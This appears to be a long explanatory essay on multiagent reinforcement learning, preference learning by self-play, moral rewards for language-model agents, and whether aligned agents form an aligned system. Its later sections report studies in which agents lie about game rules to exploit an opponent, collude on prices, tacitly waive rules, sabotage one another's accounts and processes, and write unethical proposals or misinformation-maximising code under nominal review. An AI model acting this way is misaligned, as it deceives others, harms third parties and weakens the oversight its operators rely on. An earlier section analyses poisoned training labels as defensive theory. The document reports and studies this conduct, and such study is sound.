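Research with ordinary rewards provides some evidence on conflicting interests. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses a game in which two players bargain over a pool of items that they value differently. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get nothing. The method trains several models of the game on recorded play and penalises strategies that lead to situations where the models disagree. It also favours strategies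 whose consequences remain predictable when the other player deviates.

The researchers used the real game to measure regret, the most a player could gain by deviating. With 2,000 recorded games from a mixture of five equilibria, their method's average regret was 0.64. A version without the added caution scored 0.73, not a significant difference, but a method that partly imitated the recorded play scored 1.68. With only 500 games, their method's regret rose to 1.96.

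Imitation did badly although every recorded strategy came from an equilibrium, because a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose A goes first in half of the corridor recordings and B in the other half. Two robots that separately imitate these recordings will each enter half the time, so they will both enter or both wait in half their encounters. Each will earn 0.75 on average, instead of the 1.5 the recorded robots earned. Nguyen and Wellman add that fixed data are generally not enough even to verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium, so they aim for solutions that are more likely to be close to one.

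### Corrupted data and a weaker equilibrium

The guarantees so far assume that the labels are genuine. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change a fraction ε of its entries, both trajectories and labels.

Their algorithms first estimate each agent's rewards with a method designed to withstand corrupted entries. They then estimate the Nash gap of each joint policy, also allowing for corruption, and choose the policy with the smallest estimate. For n agents and N comparisons, the Nash gap is at most roughly

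- n · ε + n/√N under uniform coverage
- n · √ε + n/√N under unilateral coverage

leaving out constants, logarithms and errors that more computation can remove. (The exponent of ε in the uniform case is actually slightly below 1.) More data reduce only the second term, so the damage from corruption remains however many labels there are. If the corrupted share falls from 4% to 1%, the damage falls to about a quarter under uniform coverage but only to half under unilateral coverage. Nobody has yet established whether a better algorithm could improve on √ε.

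Under uniform coverage, the corruption term also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a game of 26 steps, the length of those in Zhang and colleagues' particle worlds, that factor is at least e²⁶, or about 200 billion, so the guarantee is meaningful only for very short games or almost no corruption. The factor is probably this large because long trajectories can have very different total rewards, in which case the labels are nearly always the same and reveal little about the size of the difference. Nika and colleagues did not test their algorithms in experiments.

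Both algorithms also require too much computation, because they must compare all joint policies. Finding a Nash equilibrium is difficult even when the learner knows all the rewards, and researchers believe no efficient method exists for games in general. Nika and colleagues therefore propose a third algorithm that aims for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, a shared random signal can coordinate the agents, and no agent gains by deciding, before it receives its instruction, to follow another policy while the others obey.

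In the corridor, the signal could be a coin toss that decides which robot enters. Each robot then earns 1.5 on average. A robot that always entered would earn 1, because the other would also enter half the time, and one that always waited would earn 0.5, so neither gains by ignoring the coin. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one too, but the coin toss is not a Nash equilibrium, because it links the robots' choices.

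Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find because simple learning rules lead to them. The agents play many simulated rounds, and after each one, every agent shifts probability towards actions that would have done well against the others. The final joint policy is to pick one of these rounds at random and have all the agents play as they did in it. With this approach, Nika and colleagues keep the √ε limit under unilateral coverage. The running time still grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than that of a search over all joint policies.

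The weaker condition has drawbacks. The agents need a shared signal when they are deployed, which may be impossible for robots that can't communicate. An agent might also prefer to disobey its instruction after hearing it, since the condition covers only decisions made before then. And more outcomes qualify as equilibria, including wasteful ones. Suppose the signal sends both robots into the corridor half the time and sends each robot in alone a quarter of the time. They earn 0.75 each, half of what they get with the coin, but a robot that always waited would also earn 0.75, so this is an equilibrium too.

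### Whether an equilibrium is the right target

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that Nash equilibrium is an inadequate target for learning when agents have different rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who asks for an equilibrium gets a total payoff of 2 instead of 6.

Unilateral coverage can hide this problem. When the equilibrium is mutual defection, it requires data on that outcome and on the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. It doesn't require data on mutual cooperation, because both players would have to change their actions to reach it. A dataset can therefore be enough to find the equilibrium without showing that both players could do better.

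The same thing can happen when there are several equilibria, as with the two robots that had to carry a bed together by the old route or the better new one. If the recordings cover only the old route and attempts by one robot to leave it, the algorithm will probably choose the old route.

More data don't necessarily solve this, because learning can favour the safer equilibrium over the better one. For example, each robot could get a reward of 7 for carrying light loads alone, whatever the other does. It could instead go to move a heavy bed, which gives it 10 if the other robot helps and nothing if it doesn't. Both robots moving the bed is an equilibrium, and so is both carrying light loads. A robot that thinks its partner is equally likely to do either expects 5 from the bed and 7 from light loads. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents that learn independently and with some randomness tend to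 end up in the safer equilibrium.

A learner can be made to look for better equilibria. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) notes that earlier methods find an arbitrary equilibrium, and instead searches for one with a high total reward. This could help the robots with the bed, provided the learner has information about both robots changing together. It also brings back the problem of comparing different people's rewards. The search can take a lot of computation too. According to *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021), steering learning towards correlated or coarse correlated equilibria with high welfare is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Searching for a better equilibrium wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one.

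The best reason to require an equilibrium is that other outcomes may not last. If two companies agree that their agents will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by replacing its agent with one that defects. But if one hospital runs both agents and nobody else can change them, it can keep the cooperative policies in place. Equilibrium therefore seems to me the right requirement when different parties control the agents, but an unnecessary restriction when one party controls them all.

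When different parties are in control, they can also change the game, for example by fining defection. A fine of more than 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With a fine of 3, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium. The parties would have to agree on the fine and be able to detect defection. A learner would also need labels that take the fine into account, because labels collected before the fine was introduced would still lead to mutual defection.

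## Training language models with or against one another

Researchers also use Nash equilibria to train a single language model, by making it compete with copies of itself. They describe this as multiagent training, and they give the same name to training a team of models to solve problems and to training a model to treat other players well. These lines of work differ in what developers deploy, where the reward comes from and what counts as a solution:

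| | Policies in use after training | Source of the reward | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One | People's comparisons of answers | A policy that no rival beats on average |
| Joint training | A team | Usually a check of whether the answer is correct | The highest score for the team |
| Training for conduct | One or more, possibly among strangers | Payoffs in a game, sometimes with moral rewards | Cooperation, ideally of a kind that others can't exploit |

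### A policy that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start with a language model prompted to compare answers, then train it further on people's labels.

One policy's win rate against another is the average of this probability when each policy supplies one of the answers. The goal of training is to find the policy whose win rate against its toughest rival is highest. This is a two-player game in which the two players' win rates add up to 100%. In equilibrium, both players use the same policy, which no rival can beat more than half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this policy is also called a von Neumann winner. Developers deploy only this policy,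 since the opponent exists only for training.

In the earlier example of 100 raters, A wins 55% of its comparisons with each other answer, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. A fitted reward scores B highest because B wins every comparison with C, but those wins don't help against a rival policy that never answers C.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this holds in general. If there are no ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the same answer if and only if that answer beats every other answer by majority. The 45 raters who put A last would therefore get A every time. Nash learning avoids one defect of Borda count, but here it amounts to simple majority rule.

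### When preferences form a cycle

The two methods differ more when no answer beats all the others. Suppose 40 of another 100 raters rank A over B over C, 30 rank B over C over A, and 30 rank C over A over B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

No reward model can represent this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The standard fit scores A highest, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward will answer A almost every time, although 60 raters prefer C to A. The Nash policy answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and each answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

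Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures fit diverse preferences better than a single answer. They also point out that the mixture changes gradually as group sizes change, whereas a policy that maximises a fitted reward can switch abruptly between answers. But the mixture isn't proportional to group size. B is the first choice of 30 raters and appears only 20% of the time.

With three answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also consider raters who draw their rankings at random from a model in which no answer is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another. In that model, as the number of answers grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% and the chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero. The limit on relative popularity seems reasonable for matters of taste but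 not for factual questions, where a correct answer could beat any number of wrong ones.

A cycle in preferences also doesn't guarantee that the Nash policy will give varied answers. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The Nash policy gives only the fourth answer, despite the narrow majorities.

### How the penalty changes the result

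As in ordinary RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy adjusts the starting model's probabilities in the same way as RLHF does, but multiplies each of them by

exp(the answer's win rate against the policy itself / τ)

instead of a factor based on a reward. Here τ sets the price of moving. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, an economists' concept in which players choose better options more often but not always.

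If the starting model gives the first 100 raters' three answers equally often, the equilibrium policies are:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With a strong penalty, B comes first because the policy competes against a copy of itself that still answers C fairly often, and B beats C every time. B leads whenever C makes up more than a tenth of the policy's answers, the same share at which a fitted reward starts to favour B. Nash learning therefore picks the majority's favourite only when τ is small, below about 0.18 in this example.

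To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. It repeats these steps:

1. The current policy answers a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, answers the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that people prefer the first answer.
4. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely if that chance, after the penalty, is above 50%, and less likely if it is below.

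In an idealised version of the algorithm, the distance between the latest policy and the equilibrium provably shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to store many versions of a large model.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. When the opponent was a mixture of the current model and the starting model, with the starting model weighted at one eighth, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to those of an RLHF model 60% of the time. The figure was 49% after training against an exact copy and 15% after training against the starting model alone. Training against an opponent that changed with the model helped, but the experiment doesn't show that Nash learning is better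 than RLHF. No people judged the summaries, and the researchers say a fair comparison is difficult because each method depends on the quality of a different learned model.

### Newer forms of self-play

A single opponent represents only one distribution of answers at a time. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to maximise its average win rate against several opponents, such as its own earlier versions. They report better results than two-player methods on instruction-following tests. Their proof that the average policy approaches an equilibrium requires all players to face the same preference model. A variant that combines different sources of preferences has no such guarantee, although disagreement between sources is a major reason for using many opponents.

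*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes the game's payoffs are known, although developers can learn them only through costly comparisons. Its method therefore chooses answers partly for what comparing them would reveal. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to image generators.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers models that offer several answers and let the user choose. With k answers, its training method approaches a guaranteed win rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival that offers one, so a model that offers two should win at least two thirds of the time. A policy that always answers A can't achieve this for the 100 raters, because it would offer A twice and 45% of them would still prefer B. Nash learning removes variety when there is a majority winner, and in this setting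 that variety would measurably raise the win rate.

### Training a team to solve problems

Joint training produces several models that work together after training. In MAPoRL, Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, train language models to discuss a question and improve one another's answers:

1. Each model answers the question independently.
2. Over one or more further turns, each model reads everyone's earlier answers and writes a new one.
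3. A verifier, which is a separate model trained to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, scores every answer.
4. The reward for an answer combines its own score with the average score of all the answers in later turns.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all the models together, with a penalty for moving away from the starting models.

After the last turn, the models' majority answer becomes the team's answer.

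The fourth step lets a model benefit from helping others. Suppose a discussion has two turns with equal weight. If a model's first answer is wrong and scores 0.2, but contains an idea that helps the team average 0.9 on the next turn, the model earns 0.55. If its first answer scores 0.8 but the team then averages 0.2, it earns 0.5.

Park and colleagues use a simple game to explain why the models should learn together. Suppose a conventional answer is right 60% of the time and an exploratory one 30%, but both models are certain to be right on the second turn if they both explore on the first. A model gains from exploring only if its partner explores at least 75% of the time, so a model trained with a fixed partner that explores 70% of the time learns to work alone. The researchers' analysis predicts that, with these numbers, two models that adapt to each other will both learn to explore.

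The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and on a language test that asks whether one statement follows from another. To check whether the models had learned to collaborate in general, Park and colleagues trained them on one task and tested teams of three on the other:

| Test | Models | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
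| Mathematics | Original | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Mathematics | Trained on the language test | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Language | Original | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Language | Trained on mathematics | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The original models did slightly worse after discussion, while the trained ones improved. When the trained models worked alone on the task they had trained on, they scored about the same as the original models, so the gain seems to come from how they used one another's answers. Models that instead learned to copy 1,280 of the best discussions scored about 11 percentage points lower than the original models on both later turns.

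Park and colleagues also tried extra rewards for particular contributions, with less impressive results. A bonus for wrong answers that helped the majority become right raised the relevant measure by 17%, but only from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

Human preferences have almost no role in this training. The verifier learns from questions with known answers, and nobody judges whether the discussion was honest, fair or easy to follow. If the final answer is correct, a model gets the same reward for persuading a teammate with a misleading argument as with a sound one. Park and colleagues also warn that models trained to collaborate could help a malicious partner.

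Later methods have mostly kept correctness or efficiency as the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) trained teams of models to write and code, with a reward for quality, speed and low coordination overhead. They report that the teams worked three times as fast as a single agent and that their code passed 74.6% of tests. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), the method MAGRPO also trains teams for writing and coding. It gives every model credit based on how the team's joint attempt compares with others in the same group.

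A shared reward doesn't show which message helped. Teams of robots have the same credit problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent's message and checks the team's answer again. If the team succeeds 80% of the time with the message and 50% without it, the message contributed 30 percentage points.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) score messages by the information they contain. They first calculate each agent's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct option given that agent's evidence. A message's score is the amount by which it lowers the team's total surprisal. For example, a message that raises the probability from 25% to 50% for each of two teammates scores about 1.39 (2 × ln 2). The score for a request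 for information is the reduction that a truthful reply could bring. Because scores depend on evidence, confident wording alone should earn nothing, which addresses one weakness of rewarding persuasion. However, the calculation still requires a question with a known correct option.

Joint training also assumes that the team will stay together. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that agents on a network often belong to different parties and have to cooperate with partners they never trained with. Those partners may also have different goals, and a reward for correct answers does not teach a model how to treat them.

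### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote moral principles directly into the reward instead of inferring them from people's labels. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points. They left the game's name out of the prompt and labeled the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply recall what it had read about the dilemma.

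They compared four rewards. The *game* reward is the model's own payoff. The *utilitarian* reward adds up both players' payoffs. The *deontological* reward subtracts 3 points for breaking a norm, which is not to defect against a player who cooperated in the previous round. The combined reward adds this penalty to the model's own payoff. If the other player cooperated last time, the rewards are:

| This round | Game | Utilitarian | Deontological | Combined |
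|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the model cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

The game reward favours defection whatever the other player does, and the other three rewards favour cooperation. But if the other player defected last time, the norm doesn't apply, so the deontological reward is zero for either move and the combined reward favours defection.

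The models mostly learned the behavior their rewards encouraged. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, the game reward led to defection and the utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation. With the deontological reward, the model almost never violated the norm. It also learned to cooperate in general, although nothing rewarded it for cooperating with a defector. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided breaking the norm. When two models learned at the same time, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

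The selfish model's defection against tit-for-tat is odd, because permanent defection earns 1 point per round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3. A player trying to maximise its total score would cooperate, so the model probably learned from each round's immediate payoff and not from how its moves affected later rounds. If so, the contrast between selfish and moral training partly reflects the selfish model's short-sighted play.

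Moral rewards also changed a model that had already learned to be selfish. Tennant and colleagues trained it on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It cooperated less during training than models trained only on moral rewards, but behaved similarly in later tests.

### How far the moral training carried over

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves, against an opponent that moved at random. In all four, the deontological model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly always, even in a game where defection would have produced a higher total payoff. It had learned to cooperate, which maximised the total payoff in training, but had not learned to work out which move would do so in other games.

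Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned habits tied to particular words. Their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and they tended to repeat their usual choices when unrelated prompts offered the same action names without payoffs.

In *MoralReason* (2025), An and Du argue that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had generalised a moral framework. They extended 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with examples of reasoning under different ethical frameworks, and trained models on both their reasoning and their decisions. This covers a wider range of situations, but the developer still has to choose the framework. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses economists' formulas for selfish and moral players to work out the best moves, then trains a model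 to copy them. The training therefore needs no trial and error, but it also starts from a single game.

Moral training can also make a model easy to exploit, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies. For example, a model that always cooperates gets the lowest possible payoff in a prisoner's dilemma against a defector.

### Learning to cooperate with those who reciprocate

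In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to train models to cooperate without this weakness. They first trained several families of language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player maximises its own payoff. The models became greedy in all three games, even when they had started out more cooperative.

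In Trust-and-Split, their most complex game, players divide ten coins over several rounds. Private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. Each player sends the other one message and then asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, each player receives coins in proportion to their request.

If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so one earns 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the low value asks for nothing, the other earns 100, and the average is 50. Since the roles change, both players do better over time by taking turns. But in any single round, the player with the low value can gain 5 points by asking for all ten.

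Rewarding each model for the sum of both payoffs taught cooperation but left the models defenceless against greedy ones. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

own advantage now + c × (other player's advantage now) × (own recent advantages)

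where c is a positive constant. Suppose c is 0.5 and an action costs the agent 1 point but benefits the other player by 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training reinforces the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −4 and training discourages it. The agent learns to help the other player when things have been going well for it and to stop when they haven't, which produces behaviour similar to tit-for-tat.

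The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Model | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on summed payoffs | The same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on summed payoffs | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | The same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on summed payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

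Models trained with Advantage Alignment lost some of the gains from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy opponents. They also took some advantage of models that cooperated unconditionally, so the behavior they learned is closer to prudence than to generosity.

The researchers also trained a small model to maximise its own payoff against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. When the opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the small model learned to cooperate because cooperation gave it the highest payoff.

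The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, failed. The method also requires a measure of how well the other player is doing during training, though not afterwards, and it was tested only in two-player games.

A designer can also change the game instead of the models, for example by fining defectors. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four families of mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation, using six language models and four social dilemmas.

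### When cooperation becomes collusion

All these rewards take account only of the players. Suppose two shops face the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. The payoffs are the shops' profits, and lower prices benefit customers:

| Prices | Shops' total profit | Customers' benefit | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
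| Both high | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One high, one low | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both low | 2 | 8 | 10 |

A utilitarian reward that adds up the shops' profits trains both to keep prices high, which is the worst outcome when everyone, including customers, is counted. The deontological norm forbids a shop from undercutting a rival that kept its price high last time. Advantage Alignment would probably train the shops to punish undercutting, as a cartel does. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. The training methods treat collusion like any other cooperation because the reward leaves out the people it harms.

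None of the experiments with moral rewards or Advantage Alignment placed the trained models in a market, but pricing studies show that models can learn to collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this research from simple learning algorithms in 2020 to language models, which don't need long training in a particular market. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to a test of training, although it repeatedly revised the sellers' instructions to increase their profits and didn't change the models. Sellers with revised instructions learned to collude more stably than those without them, and they continued to collude in markets that were new to them.

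The evidence on how easily collusion breaks down is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% with one model and 57% with another. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, was enough to disrupt it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied language models that check each other's work and tacitly agree to waive a rule they can't satisfy. The agreement outlasted the incentive that produced it, and the agents' memory of their interaction was often enough to sustain it. An operator who removes the incentive may therefore also have to reset the agents' memories.

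A more direct remedy is to include third parties in the reward. If the shops' utilitarian reward included customers, low prices would be best for each shop whatever the other did. But a developer would have to know who the customers are, estimate how much they benefit and decide how to weigh that against profit. Outside a game with a payoff table, the developer may overlook some of the people an agent's cooperation affects.

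## Whether aligned agents add up to an aligned system

Developers usually test one model at a time, then deploy many copies of it, or several different models, in the same system. That is safe only if alignment composes, meaning that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls this the prevailing assumption in AI safety research and argues against it.

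The argument for the assumption has three premises:

1. Each agent, when tested alone, meets its behaviour specification, which is the developer's published account of how the model should behave.
2. Those tests cover the situations that the agent will meet in a group.
3. A group produces a bad outcome only if some agent in it does something bad.

If all three premises are true, no agent in the group does anything bad, so the group produces no bad outcome. Developers can check the first by testing, but the other two are claims about groups.

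### Bad outcomes without a bad act

Suppose two people each have an agent that is perfectly loyal to its user, and the agents meet in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Both agents defect, and the users get 1 point each, when they would have had 3 each if both agents had cooperated. Neither agent lied, broke a rule or misunderstood its user, and an agent that cooperated while the other defected would have earned its user 0 instead of 1. Both agents therefore meet a specification that asks only for loyalty, even though the outcome is bad for both users.

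Someone who thinks aligned agents add up to an aligned system could answer that defecting was a bad act, and that a good specification would require agents to consider the other user too. This keeps the premise but makes the specification harder to write, because someone has to decide how much an agent owes to people it doesn't work for. Users also may not want an agent that accepts 0 points so that a stranger can have 5.

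Calling any agent misaligned if it contributed to a bad outcome would avoid that decision, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues against doing so. It gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system did nothing wrong by the standards of the time, but it would become misaligned in hindsight if transformers later caused severe harm. Under this definition, every bad outcome involves a misaligned agent, and no test before deployment could show that an agent is aligned.

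Experiments with language models have produced similar cases. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a quirk that is harmless in one agent can become a failure of the whole system. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

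A group can also choose badly because its members fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. The agents misjudged what to share and whom to believe, but none was trying to pick the worse option.

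Sometimes the users' instructions are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell any copy about the others. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that killed competing processes. Sabotage is a bad act, so these fights don't count against the third premise, but a test of one agent alone would not have revealed them. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or didn't end. In several Mythos 5 runs the agents held a speed contest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two users would not get what they asked for, however well the agents behaved.

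### A consultancy and a software team

Agents may also behave worse in a group than they do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Agents in a team had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. Each task resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, such as for discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the teams, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate the discussion itself, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between it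 and the teams.

The other two tasks involve software. One is to recommend 50 news articles that will get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tend to get more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Language models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, the behaviour specification Anthropic uses to train its models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code and counted false articles and missed sepsis cases.

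With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored higher than single agents on business value and 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused requests more often, and refusals scored near the maximum on ethics. Without the refusals, the ethics gap was 2.27 points, so most of it came from what the proposals recommended. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also scored the teams lower on ethics, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

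In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and notes that its most profitable customers are often poor households that refinance and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these households and proposed fairer loans, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed finding customers through postcodes where households earn less than $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators, scoring 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

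### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues identify two mechanisms from the teams' transcripts. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents responsible for the whole proposal raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering them. A single agent saw the entire request and always reasoned explicitly about ethics. Single-agent tests therefore cover a different situation from the one most agents in the team face, so the second premise fails.

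In one run of the news task, a team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another agent's code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the team's 50 recommendations, 88% were false, compared with 20% for the single agent. This could have been a programming mistake rather than a decision to put views before truth. Shen and colleagues accept that failures of ability can cause failures of alignment, and people who read the false articles would be no better off if the cause was a mistake.

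The other mechanism is that objections didn't reach the final product. Some consultancy agents raised concerns by email, but colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. Other agents added warnings to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests, so the team had little oversight despite appearing to have it.

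The transcripts make both mechanisms plausible, but they don't show how much of the gap each one caused. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and connections, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. By contrast, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that changing only the order in which agents speak dramatically changes the outcome. Its agents took turns in one conversation instead of exchanging emails, which may be why the order mattered more.

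### The same tasks with a better-trained model

The gap could simply mean that Opus 4.1 was not aligned well enough. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far teams scored above or below single agents, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
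|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. The single agents' scores barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from better behavior in teams. Most of the teams' business advantage also disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from the unethical proposals.

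In the news task, ethics scores rose by 0.213 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 for both single agents and teams, so teams still scored 0.142 lower than single agents. But a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored 0.071 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent (0.213 − 0.142). A developer who cares about the result, and not about whether aligned agents make an aligned team, could reasonably count that as progress.

A few teams of Opus 4.5 agents still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy tasks, one about a car factory and the other about an election. In the software tasks, ethics scores with Opus 4.5 fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

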